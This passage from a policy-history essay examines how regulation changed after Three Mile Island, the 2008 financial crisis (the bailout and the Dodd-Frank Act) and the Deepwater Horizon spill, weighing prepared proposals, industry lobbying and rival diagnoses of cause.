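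Protesters and some members of Congress thought the technology itself was unsafe. Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of complex, tightly coupled systems from this accident, also believed that better operators would not prevent the next one. The federal government never acted on this view, but Sweden partly did. After a referendum in March 1980, its parliament resolved to close the country's reactors by 2010, though it later abandoned that date.

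Kemeny blamed the accident on "people-related" problems, which covered operators, designers and regulators. The problems in each group could be fixed while the plants kept running. This diagnosis also suited the White House, which wanted both reform and the electricity the plants produced. But his report cannot have produced all the remedies credited to it, because the NRC and the industry had begun some of them while he was still taking evidence.

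### The ten-mile emergency zone

Before the accident, the NRC required off-site emergency planning only within about three miles of a plant, according to Hastie. The accident showed that this was too little, and within a year and a half officials had to plan for evacuation out to about ten miles.

The 10-mile figure was older than the accident. In 1976 the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency formed a task force to decide how far planning should extend. After looking at the accidents that plants were built to withstand and at much worse ones, the task force chose about 10 miles for direct exposure to a radioactive cloud and about 50 miles for contaminated food. It published these distances as NUREG-0396 in December 1978, three months before the accident. By September 1978 the NRC had been receiving comments on a second draft, and in August it had proposed a rule to extend planning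 beyond the old zone.

Walker writes that the commissioners agreed on the zones without much discussion after the accident, and the rule the NRC proposed cited the task force's report for the zones. The agency also reissued a study of evacuation and sheltering by Aldrich, McGrath and Rasmussen (1978) because the accident had revived interest in it.

Officials adopted the distance in the draft, even though Hendrie had told the country that people within twenty miles of the plant might have to leave. Officials starting from scratch could easily have chosen twenty miles, so their choice is stronger evidence for the role of prepared proposals than a resemblance between two documents would be.

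Making a licence depend on an approved evacuation plan was much more contentious. Congress's auditors had recommended this in a report dated March 30, 1979, which they must have written before the accident. The industry feared that a state or county could then close a plant by refusing to write a plan. The House rejected an amendment to tie new licences to state evacuation plans, and the Senate narrowly defeated three attempts to let the NRC write plans for states that would not cooperate. The NRC nevertheless ruled in August 1980 that it would not license any new plant without a satisfactory plan.

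The industry's fear proved justified at Shoreham, on Long Island. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate residents safely and declined to take part in planning. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

The utilities' chief executives formed a committee within two weeks of the accident. When Kemeny reported in October, they were already setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in Atlanta that December. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

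Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about twenty people to a plant for two weeks. Some are INPO staff, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work, interview staff and check maintenance against INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives learn one another's results at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also cost money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

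Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls this system "communitarian" regulation and considers it surprisingly successful. The title refers to the companies' motive for cooperating, since each knew after Three Mile Island that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the NRC against all of them. The founders of Responsible Care had a similar motive but at first set up no such inspections.

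Peer pressure sometimes needed the NRC's backing to work. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then put his criticisms to the utility's board, which took INPO much more seriously now that the utility was losing money on a closed plant. The company's top executives left in 1988.

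INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had escaped an accident like Three Mile Island's in 1977, found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion in time. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders cannot test its effect on safety as King and Lenox tested Responsible Care's effect on pollution. Nader's energy group sued for the reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold its copies.

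American reactors did become more reliable. They produced less than 60 percent of their possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. This fits Rees's account, though stricter NRC rules, growing experience and competition among electricity producers could also explain part of the change.

### Reactor building before and after 1979

Utilities in the United States were already ordering far fewer reactors and cancelling others before the accident at Three Mile Island, although many people believe the accident ended reactor construction. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978, and by the end of 1978 they had cancelled more than 40. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected after the oil shock of 1973, while interest rates and construction costs had risen. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered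 after 1973.

Utilities kept building reactors after the 1979 accident. The NRC resumed licensing in 1980, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already begun.

The accident did make a bad situation worse, and it probably helped to prolong a halt in orders that had other causes. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes half-built plants that had to meet new standards and went bankrupt, and attributes about 100 cancellations to cost. That number seems to include reactors that utilities had dropped before the accident. The magazine also cites a 1995 study in the Journal of Applied Econometrics, which estimated that existing plants lost more than 90 percent of their expected future profits after the accident. If this is even roughly right, the new rules gave utilities another reason not to order reactors again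 when demand recovered. The NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012.

### Whether policy changed much

*Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005) summarises Birkland's argument that the accident gave an already powerful anti-nuclear movement a rallying cry but had no real effect on policy. Birkland contrasted the accident with oil spills, where a visible event gave reformers new strength in Congress.

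Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner at the time, told The Nation that nuclear regulation divides into the years before and after the accident. The NRC hired 146 inspectors, and Carter signed a law that set harsher penalties and required evacuation plans. The utilities' own inspectors also visited every plant.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as policy. Congress passed nothing like the Oil Pollution Act, and the country kept its reactors and its five-member commission, so someone who studies the congressional agenda can reasonably say that little changed. But the NRC already had broad legal powers, so it could change training, instruments and emergency plans without a new statute. For anyone who worked in a plant or lived near one, the changes were large. "No real effect" is too strong, even if Birkland was right that Congress never settled whether the country should use nuclear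 power.

Some reforms were proposed but never adopted. The NRC considered extending its regulations to accidents worse than those plants were designed to withstand, but gave up the effort in the 1980s, according to *Testing the NRC* (2019). European regulators began requiring filters that remove radioactivity from gas vented from an overheating reactor building. American regulators did not, and Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* reports that the industry considered the filters too costly. Japan did not require them either, and the unfiltered gas released at Fukushima contaminated land that about 100,000 people had to leave.

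Enforcement later weakened as well. At the 1979 hearing, Senator Pete Domenici called the NRC a "rickety regulatory structure" that Congress must upgrade. In the 1990s, according to The Nation, he threatened to gut the agency unless it went easier on the industry, and the agency's fines fell markedly by the end of the decade. The Nation strongly favours regulation. Fines could also have fallen because plants were better run, so the fall alone does not show that plants became less safe.

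### The 2025 order to reform the regulator

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order to reform the NRC. He blamed the agency's caution for the small number of new reactors, which was almost the opposite of Kemeny's complaint that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. The order limited reviews of new reactor applications to 18 months and gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. It also required the agency to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The other is that plants should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", not just below a legal limit.

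The accident shows why people disagree about the model. In May 1979 federal scientists used this kind of reasoning to estimate that the released radiation would cause about one additional cancer death among some two million people within fifty miles, too few to detect. A later study of 32,135 people who had lived within five miles found no consistent evidence that the radiation had affected mortality. Supporters of the order can argue that plants spend heavily to prevent harms too small to measure. But a risk too small to measure in one population may still exist, and it could matter if many more people were exposed.

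Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object that officials are reconsidering these principles without a well-tested replacement. They also think the order reduces the NRC's independence and that AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to hurry. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, which supports their concern about independence. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019, once the owner restarts it.

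The order also overstates the regulator's influence on construction. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s largely because they no longer expected to need them, and faster licensing would not have changed that. Faster licensing may matter more now that companies want the power.

### What each of the four views explains

Proposals prepared before the accident best explain the details of emergency planning. The ten-mile zone came from a finished report, and the resident inspectors came from an existing programme. INPO fits this explanation less well, because the utilities designed it after the accident and opened it within nine months. They could do so without an old draft or a majority in Congress because a small group of executives agreed that an institution was needed.

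The utilities' influence explains why their own institute's inspections grew alongside the NRC's, and probably why filters and rules on the worst accidents did not follow. It cannot explain the 1980 rule on evacuation plans, which the industry opposed and which forced the owner of Shoreham to give up a finished plant.

Telephone lines, simulators and better gauges were easy to require because they were cheap compared with a reactor and needed no scientific advance. But European and American regulators had the same filters available and made different decisions about them, so availability alone did not determine whether a government would require a device.

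The way the accident was framed explains the limits of the response better than it explains the details. Once Carter had accepted that people and institutions were at fault, it made sense to retrain operators and reorganise the NRC rather than close reactors. But he had reasons to prefer that account: oil was expensive, dozens of reactors were close to completion, and most voters still opposed shutting the existing ones.

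## The 2008 financial crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

In October 2008, Congress passed an emergency law that gave the Treasury $700 billion to stop the financial panic. In July 2010 it passed its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, to make another crisis less likely. The official inquiry into the crisis reported six months later, so Congress didn't have its report when it passed the reform, whereas President Carter had an inquiry's report when he decided how to respond to Three Mile Island.

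### The rescue memo and how the plan changed

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) financed its sale to J.P. Morgan. The Treasury had no plan ready in case a larger firm followed. Swagel (2009), a Treasury official during the crisis, recalls that he and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo of options and revised it more than a dozen times that spring. In April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took the two of them to discuss it with Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman. They called the plan "Break the Glass", after the fire alarms that people use only in an emergency. It had four options:

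- buy the mortgage securities that banks could no longer sell
- insure those securities against losses
- buy shares in banks, which would give them more capital to absorb losses
- refinance risky home loans into loans that the government guaranteed

Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund, but nobody asked Congress for it. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought Congress would agree only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was about to collapse. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, recall that Treasury officials also worried that a refusal by Congress might itself set off the collapse. So the memo stayed inside the Treasury, as one of the ideas that Friedman described as "lying around" for use in a crisis.

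Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and investors began pulling money out of funds they had thought were as safe as bank accounts. On September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. Paulson had chosen this approach, the memo's first option, because he disliked government ownership of banks and thought that talk of it would frighten investors. The House rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. The House passed an amended bill on October 3.

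Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would invest $250 billion in banks instead. Buying securities had proved too slow, because there were more than 20,000 kinds to price and the Treasury's advisers did not expect to run even a test auction before December. Investing in banks would also support more lending per dollar. A dollar spent on securities removes a dollar of them from a bank's books, whereas Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of new capital lets a bank lend $8 to $12. On that estimate, $250 billion could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion of lending.

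The switch was legal because the law let Paulson, after consulting Bernanke, buy any financial instrument if he judged the purchase necessary for stability. Swagel denies that this was a bait-and-switch, and writes that an open proposal to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. But Jester and colleagues report that, before the House approved the bill, Paulson told President Bush that a capital programme would probably be necessary. Both accounts can be true if Paulson changed his mind in the last few days. Even so, members who thought they were voting for asset purchases had some reason to feel misled.

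The memo listed the remedy that officials eventually used, putting capital into banks, but not the terms. Staff had been working on a plan to match whatever banks raised from private investors, but by October hardly any private investors were willing to put money in. Staff wrote new terms in four days. The Treasury would buy nonvoting preferred shares, and banks would pay a dividend of 5 percent for five years. The dividend would then rise to 9 percent to encourage banks to buy the government out. Britain had announced its own plan to put capital into banks on October 8, so American officials might have reached the same remedy without the memo. The memo may have helped mainly because officials had already argued through the options.

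In October 2007 Treasury economists designed another plan, a subsidy for lenders who cut interest rates for struggling homeowners. The Bush administration did not want to spend public money on borrowers whom many voters considered irresponsible. The Obama administration adopted the idea in 2009.

### Four provisions and their origins

President Obama outlined his reforms in June 2009 and signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. Nearly all Republicans opposed it. The Senate passed it with 60 votes, the minimum needed to overcome a filibuster, so a single wavering senator could demand changes.

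| Provision | Earlier proposal | Who resisted | What Congress or regulators exempted or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer finance agency | Elizabeth Warren's article, summer 2007 | Banks, the US Chamber of Commerce, most Republicans | Car dealers exempt; existing regulators still examine smaller banks; other regulators can veto its rules |
| Volcker rule | Group of Thirty report, January 2009 | Large banks and, for a year, the Obama administration | Trading for customers and hedging allowed; small stakes in hedge funds allowed |
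| Central clearing of derivatives | A regulator's request for comments, May 1998 | In 1998 the Treasury, the Fed and the securities regulator; in 2010 the banks that deal in derivatives | Companies hedging ordinary business risks exempt; most foreign-exchange swaps exempt from 2012 |
| Stricter rules for the largest banks | The Fed's stress tests and the Treasury's plan, both 2009 | Large banks; some senators wanted to break the banks up instead | Negotiators dropped a $19 billion fee on large firms |

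The consumer agency has the clearest origin, in a proposal by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard. Her article *Unsafe at Any Rate* pointed out that no shop could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, while lenders could sell a mortgage with the same chance of putting a family out of its home. Warren thought the difference was regulation. Bank regulators cared first about whether banks were sound, and companies with no federal supervisor had made 52 percent of the subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued in 2005. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products such as toasters.

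*Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009) records that by 2009 both chambers had bills to create a Financial Product Safety Commission, and the administration had proposed its own version. Congress placed the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Fed, which also pays for it. A proposal to require lenders to offer simple, standard loans was dropped early. When the bureau opened in July 2011, Democracy (2011), the magazine that had published Warren's article, called it "a Democracy idea". The claim is a good one, because Congress built the institution Warren had described when it could more easily have told the existing regulators to protect borrowers better.

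The Volcker rule bars banks from proprietary trading (trading with their own money for their own profit) and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Fed, had led the group that wrote the Group of Thirty's report. The report's first recommendation, which Krawiec quotes in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, would have limited large proprietary trading through strict capital requirements instead of banning it.

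Obama's economic advisers resisted the Volcker Rule throughout 2009. On January 19, 2010, amid public anger about bonuses at bailed-out firms, the Republican Scott Brown won Edward Kennedy's old Senate seat in Massachusetts. Two days later Obama endorsed the rule with Volcker beside him. The bill's backers soon needed Brown's vote, which he gave only after winning changes that reportedly protected two Massachusetts firms, Fidelity and State Street. One change let banks put up to 3 percent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds.

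The proposal for the Volcker Rule was as ready in June 2009, when the administration left it out of its reform plan, as in January 2010, when the administration backed it, so readiness cannot explain its success. It is also doubtful that the rule addressed the cause of the crisis. Separate proprietary trading desks had earned only about 3 percent of banks' revenue, and Benn Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the crisis would have unfolded the same way with the rule in force.

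Central clearing had a longer history. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. When two firms make such a contract privately, each relies on the other to pay. A clearinghouse stands between them, collects collateral from both, and pays if one of them fails. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for comments on whether private derivatives needed more regulation, including clearing. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected publicly the same day. That autumn Congress suspended her agency's power to act, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

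In September 2008 the insurer AIG, which had sold private contracts insuring mortgage securities, could not meet its obligations and needed an $85 billion loan from the Fed. Born's request had been a set of questions, so Congress could not copy it when it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. But Congress did have a working model in a London clearinghouse that had handled interest-rate contracts since 1999. When Lehman failed, the clearinghouse closed out the firm's very large portfolio without losses to other members.

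The crisis shaped the Dodd-Frank Act's rules for the largest banks more than it shaped the act's other rules. In early 2009 the Fed tested whether the 19 largest banking companies could survive a deeper recession, and published the results. The act made such stress tests annual for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It also required them to hold more capital and to write "living wills", plans for closing themselves in bankruptcy. Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman proposed a cap on banks' size that would reportedly have forced Citigroup and Goldman Sachs to shrink. The Senate rejected it by 61 votes to 33, with 27 Democrats against, although the proposal was fully drafted and several well-known economists wanted big banks broken up.

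### Lobbying over the rules

The act contained 330 provisions that required or allowed agencies to write rules, and the Volcker rule was among the vaguest. Regulators had to find a way to distinguish banks that buy bonds to sell to customers later from banks that buy them as a bet, even though both may make identical trades.

Krawiec studied the nearly 15 months between the signing of the act and the regulators' first proposed rule. This stage is usually hidden, but agencies had begun publishing logs of their meetings on Dodd-Frank, and a new council of regulators had asked the public for letters. Of the roughly 8,000 it received, 91 percent were versions of one form letter, organised by three campaign groups. Another 515 came from people writing in their own words. These letters averaged 86 words, and one consisted only of the word "regulate". Their writers were furious with the banks but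 gave the regulators almost no advice on what counted as proprietary trading. The longest letter, from a securities industry association, ran to 19,500 words.

The meetings were more lopsided:

| Who met the agencies about the Volcker rule | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing them | 35 |
| Industry associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 19 |
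| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors, and their staffs | 12 |

The first three rows make up 93.1 percent of the total. J.P. Morgan Chase alone appears 27 times. The figures count a joint meeting once for each organisation present, so they are a better measure of attendance than of the number of separate conversations. Krawiec also expected some firms, such as hedge funds, to lobby for a strict rule because they compete with banks' trading desks. She found that the funds mostly worried about losing the banks' investments and asked for a narrow rule too, so regulators could not count on rival firms to correct one another.

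Krawiec says she measured attempts at influence, not whether they succeeded. Even under a perfectly fair process, banks would have had more to discuss than anyone else, because the rule applied to them. Ban and You (2019), in *Presence and influence in lobbying*, came a little closer to measuring results. They collected data on lobbying over Dodd-Frank by more than 2,900 organisations, in Congress and at the SEC, and recorded which ones the SEC cited in its final rules. Organisations that had met the SEC or hired its former employees were much more likely to be cited. Trade associations and members of Congress were also more likely to be cited than other commenters.

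However, an agency can cite a letter to reject it, and well-connected organisations may also write better letters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* reports that, across SEC rules generally, the agency cited experts far more often than their effect on the rules would predict, which is a reason to doubt that a citation shows influence. The same research found that firms that met with the agency were about 7 percentage points more likely to see its proposals match their views, a modest advantage.

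Official lobbying records miss much of this work because the disclosure law exempts comment letters and many other contacts with agencies. LSE (2024) describes the pattern as widespread among large financial institutions and the most profitable law firms, and adds that most scholarship omits these advocates.

The five agencies responsible adopted the final Volcker rule on December 10, 2013, more than three years after the act. Krawiec and Liu report in *The Volcker Rule* that the Fed then gave banks until July 2017 to give up some of their existing fund investments. Volcker remarked that bankers who advised others on reorganising whole industries apparently could not reorganise themselves in five years. The act had also required banks to move their riskier derivatives into separate companies, but in December 2014 Congress repealed most of that clause in a spending bill, using language that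 Citigroup had largely drafted.

### Rival causes and a late inquiry

People who agreed on the events of 2008 disagreed about what lay behind them, and each account suggested a different law.

One account blames deregulation. Congress had exempted private derivatives from most regulation in 2000, and regulators had let lenders loosen their standards. In *Bank Lobbying*, Igan and Lambert (2019) reviewed research on the years before the crisis and concluded that banks' growing political power had weakened support for tighter rules and so encouraged risk. This account fits AIG well. It is weaker when it blames the 1999 repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated ordinary banking from investment banking, because Bear Stearns and Lehman were investment banks that the old law would not have affected.

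A second explanation for the crisis is housing policy. The federal government had pressed lenders to serve poorer borrowers, and investors assumed that it backed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. Treasury advisers found in August 2008 that both were deeply insolvent, and the government took control of them in September. Yet private firms packaged most of the worst subprime loans, and countries without similar companies, such as Spain and Ireland, also had housing bubbles.

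Those foreign bubbles fit better with a third account, global imbalances. China and the oil exporters saved far more than they invested at home, and their money lowered interest rates elsewhere. This helps explain why credit was cheap, but not why American banks used it so badly. No banking law could have changed how much China saved. In the most popular account, reckless banks borrowed heavily, gambled and then took public money. People who held this view called for prosecutions, which were rare, and for restraints such as the Volcker rule.

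In May 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to determine what had caused the crisis. Democrats chose six of its members and Republicans chose four. In the commission's January 2011 report, the six Democratic appointees called the crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, excessive borrowing and poor management at large firms. Three Republican appointees dissented, arguing that a worldwide credit bubble had mattered more than American regulation. The fourth, Peter Wallison, dissented separately and blamed housing policy.

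Some of the members came to the inquiry with explanations based on views they had held for years, much as Kingdon's advocates have their solutions ready before a problem arises. Swagel notes that Wallison had long warned about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Brooksley Born, who was in the majority, had warned about derivatives as a regulator in 1998.

The commission could not have shaped the Dodd-Frank Act, because Congress passed the act in July 2010 and the commission's report was not due until December. Legislators evidently did not need to agree on a cause before acting. If they had waited until 2011, the bill would probably have failed, because it had passed the Senate with no votes to spare and Republicans won the House that November. An inquiry meant to guide a law therefore has to start early and report fast, which is hard for a body that Congress must first create and staff. Balleisen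 and colleagues recommend standing expert agencies that can investigate causes as soon as a crisis occurs. Such an agency might also have avoided a split along party lines, though perhaps not on a subject as political as housing.

### The 2018 relaxation, Silicon Valley Bank and the consumer bureau

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the strictest bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Fed decide which rules to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for the change. Its supporters argued that medium-sized banks had not caused the crisis and could not afford to comply as the largest banks did. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015.

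Silicon Valley Bank had grown to $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The Fed's own review blamed the bank's managers first, but also the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision. It estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the older, stricter liquidity requirement, which made banks hold assets they could sell quickly. Defenders of the 2018 law that loosened the rules reply that the Fed's stress tests at the time assumed falling interest rates, so they would have missed the problem. That is true, but it doesn't address the liquidity requirement.

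Congress passed no comparable reform after the failure. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks that July. Banks campaigned against them, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 the Fed said it would cut the planned increase for the biggest banks by about half.

The consumer bureau has been weakened without a repeal, and it began 2026 with its legal powers largely intact but much of its work suspended. Its designers funded it through the Fed to keep Congress from withholding its money, and gave it a single director whom the president could not easily dismiss. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, which left one appointee in control of the whole agency. In February 2025 the Trump administration's acting director told staff to stop nearly all work. The administration then tried to dismiss about 1,500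 of some 1,700 employees, but the courts blocked the dismissals while a lawsuit continued. That July, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The administration next argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw money from the Fed while the Fed was losing money. A federal judge rejected this argument, and in January 2026 the acting director requested $145 million.

### What decided the contents

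The consumer bureau is better evidence for the view that prepared proposals matter than anything in the Oil Pollution Act, because Congress chose it over an easier alternative. The same view does not explain the rules for the largest banks well. Officials invented the stress tests during the crisis, and Congress had ample time to write them into law over the next sixteen months.

Incumbents mostly lost on the broad provisions and won on definitions, dates and exemptions. This mostly fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. Car dealers, however, won their exemption from the consumer bureau openly, while the bill was front-page news. Almost every congressional district has car dealers, and they could present themselves as small local businesses when few politicians wanted to be seen helping Wall Street. *Banks' Lobbying Determinants* found that after the bill was announced, lobbying rose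 significantly among banks that earned more from trading and securitisation, the firms with the most to lose from the bill.

The government made one choice under each law, the 2008 bailout law and the Dodd-Frank Act, because a workable method already existed. The Treasury bought bank shares in October 2008 because it could do so within days, while its planned auctions for mortgage securities were months away. Congress could require clearing in Dodd-Frank because clearinghouses had already survived Lehman's failure.

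No single account of what caused the crisis prevailed, and Congress combined remedies based on several accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act's clearest omission was housing finance, where it left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as they were. One would expect this from a majority that rejected the view that housing policy caused the crisis. But the two companies and other government programmes were then supporting most new American mortgages, so even legislators who held that view had a strong reason to delay changing the companies.

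## Deepwater Horizon

BP stopped the flow of oil from its Macondo well on July 15, 2010, six days before President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for banks. Congress passed no comparable law on offshore drilling, although the well had released about twenty times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. Most of the response came from the oil industry and the Department of the Interior, which leases the seabed to oil companies and regulates their drilling.

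### The drilling moratorium

Like the NRC in 1979, Interior could act without a new statute. In late May 2010 it banned new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, told companies already drilling such wells to stop and secure them, and said it would consider no applications for six months. Officials wanted to give Obama's new national commission time to investigate.

In June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the ban as too broad. In July Interior issued a second ban, which was based on the kind of blowout preventer a rig used instead of water depth but had nearly the same effect. According to *Reform in Real Time* (Carrigan 2017), the department lifted it in October, about six weeks early, under pressure from the industry and the Gulf states. Companies then had to meet new safety requirements before they could drill, so the first deep-water permit came only at the end of February 2011.

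### What Congress passed and what it left alone

On July 30, 2010, the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have written a reorganisation of the regulator into law and removed the limit on oil companies' liability for spill damage. It also included a new fee on oil and gas production and money to buy conservation land, which gave opponents reasons to vote no that had little to do with the spill.

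In the Senate, Majority Leader Harry Reid combined his own drilling reforms with subsidies for home insulation and natural gas vehicles. Democrats held 59 seats, one too few to overcome a filibuster, and some Democrats from oil states opposed unlimited liability. Reid postponed the vote in early August and never held it. Republicans won the House that November.

The liability limit dated from the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The owner of an offshore well had to pay the whole cost of a cleanup, but only up to $75 million for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income. In May 2010 Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey tried to raise the limit to $10 billion. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska blocked him, arguing that only the largest companies could insure themselves for that much. BP then weakened the case for urgency by promising to ignore the limit, and in June it agreed to set up a $20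 billion fund for claims. The limit would not have protected BP anyway, because it does not apply to a company that is grossly negligent, and a federal judge ruled in 2014 that BP had been. But a small, careful company might cause the next large spill, and its victims could collect little. In 2014 the Interior Department raised the limit to about $134 million to adjust for inflation, the most it could do without Congress.

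Public attention fell quickly. Carrigan counted 20 articles about offshore oil and gas in the New York Times and the Washington Post in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. By August the count was nearing its usual level. In a Gallup poll a month after the blowout, people who put the environment ahead of energy production led by 16 percentage points. By March 2011 those who preferred production led by nine, their largest lead since Gallup began asking in 2001. Congress held 13 hearings that dealt with offshore regulation in 2010 and three in 2012.

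Reformers in 2010 also lacked two things that had helped the Oil Pollution Act: further spills during the debate and bills dating from the 1970s.

Congress did pass one substantial law, the RESTORE Act of July 2012. It directed 80 percent of the Clean Water Act civil penalties from the spill to restoring the Gulf coast instead of to a national oil spill fund. Much of the money went directly to the five Gulf states. BP later agreed to pay $5.5 billion in penalties and the rig's owner, Transocean, $1 billion, so the Gulf received more than $5 billion. The Senate had supported the measure 76 to 22. Unlike the 2010 bill, it cost the oil industry nothing, because it changed only who received the penalties, and Republican senators from the Gulf had as much reason as Democrats to want the money.

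### A reckless company, a failing industry or a conflicted regulator

At a House hearing in June 2010, executives of ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell blamed BP, testifying that they would have designed or drilled the well differently. Later court cases also put most of the blame on BP. The company pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the eleven deaths, and a judge found it grossly negligent and assigned it 67 percent of the fault, with 30 percent for Transocean and 3 percent for Halliburton, which had cemented the well.

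The national commission disagreed that the problem was confined to BP. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) quotes its finding that the "clear root cause" was a "failure of industry management". The commission pointed out that Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies all over the world. The companies' spill response plans also contained embarrassing evidence. Jaffe and Olinger (2010), writing in The Denver Post, reported that BP's Gulf plan listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live there. At the June hearing, Representative Edward Markey showed that some of BP's rivals listed walruses in their plans too. The companies had evidently copied much of the same document.

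A third group blamed the regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS). The agency leased seabed, collected the government's share of the revenue, and policed the drilling. Jaffe and Olinger called it a "conflicted agency" torn between regulating the industry and befriending it. People with very different politics agreed. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) argued that regulatory failures had made the disaster possible, and the free-market Cato Institute's *MMS Captured by Industry* (2010) cited reports that the industry had often written the agency's rules.

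These accounts are compatible, and the government acted on all three. It prosecuted BP, wrote rules for every operator and broke up the agency.

### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

On May 19, 2010, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS, which had about 1,600 employees, split up. He said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The revenue office became separate in October 2010. A year later the rest was divided into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which policed the drilling. Salazar issued his order in the same week that Obama created the national commission, so he could not have been following its findings.

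Congress had been discussing how to reorganise MMS for years, but Carrigan found that none of the bills proposed before the spill would have divided it. In 2009 Representative Nick Rahall of West Virginia proposed merging it with the office that managed oil and gas on federal land, because he thought poor coordination between the two was costing taxpayers millions in lost royalties (the payments companies make for oil and gas they extract). The House passed Rahall's bill in July 2010, after the blowout, but by then it had been rewritten to separate leasing, safety and revenue.

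The bill kept its number and sponsor, but it now addressed conflicts of interest instead of lost revenue, and its remedy changed accordingly. Salazar's new structure had a precedent in Britain, which had separated the two functions after Piper Alpha. An Interior official later described separation as a best practice in countries such as Norway.

### Carrigan's critique and the replies to it

Carrigan thinks the diagnosis of conflicting missions was mostly wrong. Until 1982, the US Geological Survey collected royalties through 11 regional offices run mainly by scientists, and a government panel estimated that it lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. MMS was created to fix this, so Interior put the new agency's revenue staff together in Colorado, while its offshore staff worked near the Gulf. The two groups were so separate that they struggled to exchange data on companies' oil production.

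The agency's most notorious scandal, which became public in 2008, involved revenue collection. Investigators found that employees of a small royalty programme, none of whom regulated drilling, had accepted gifts and trips from oil companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The agency's critics had also focused on revenue. The Project On Government Oversight (2012), a watchdog group, had issued five reports on MMS since 1995, mainly about lost royalties. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports on the agency's revenue work and seven on its offshore management.

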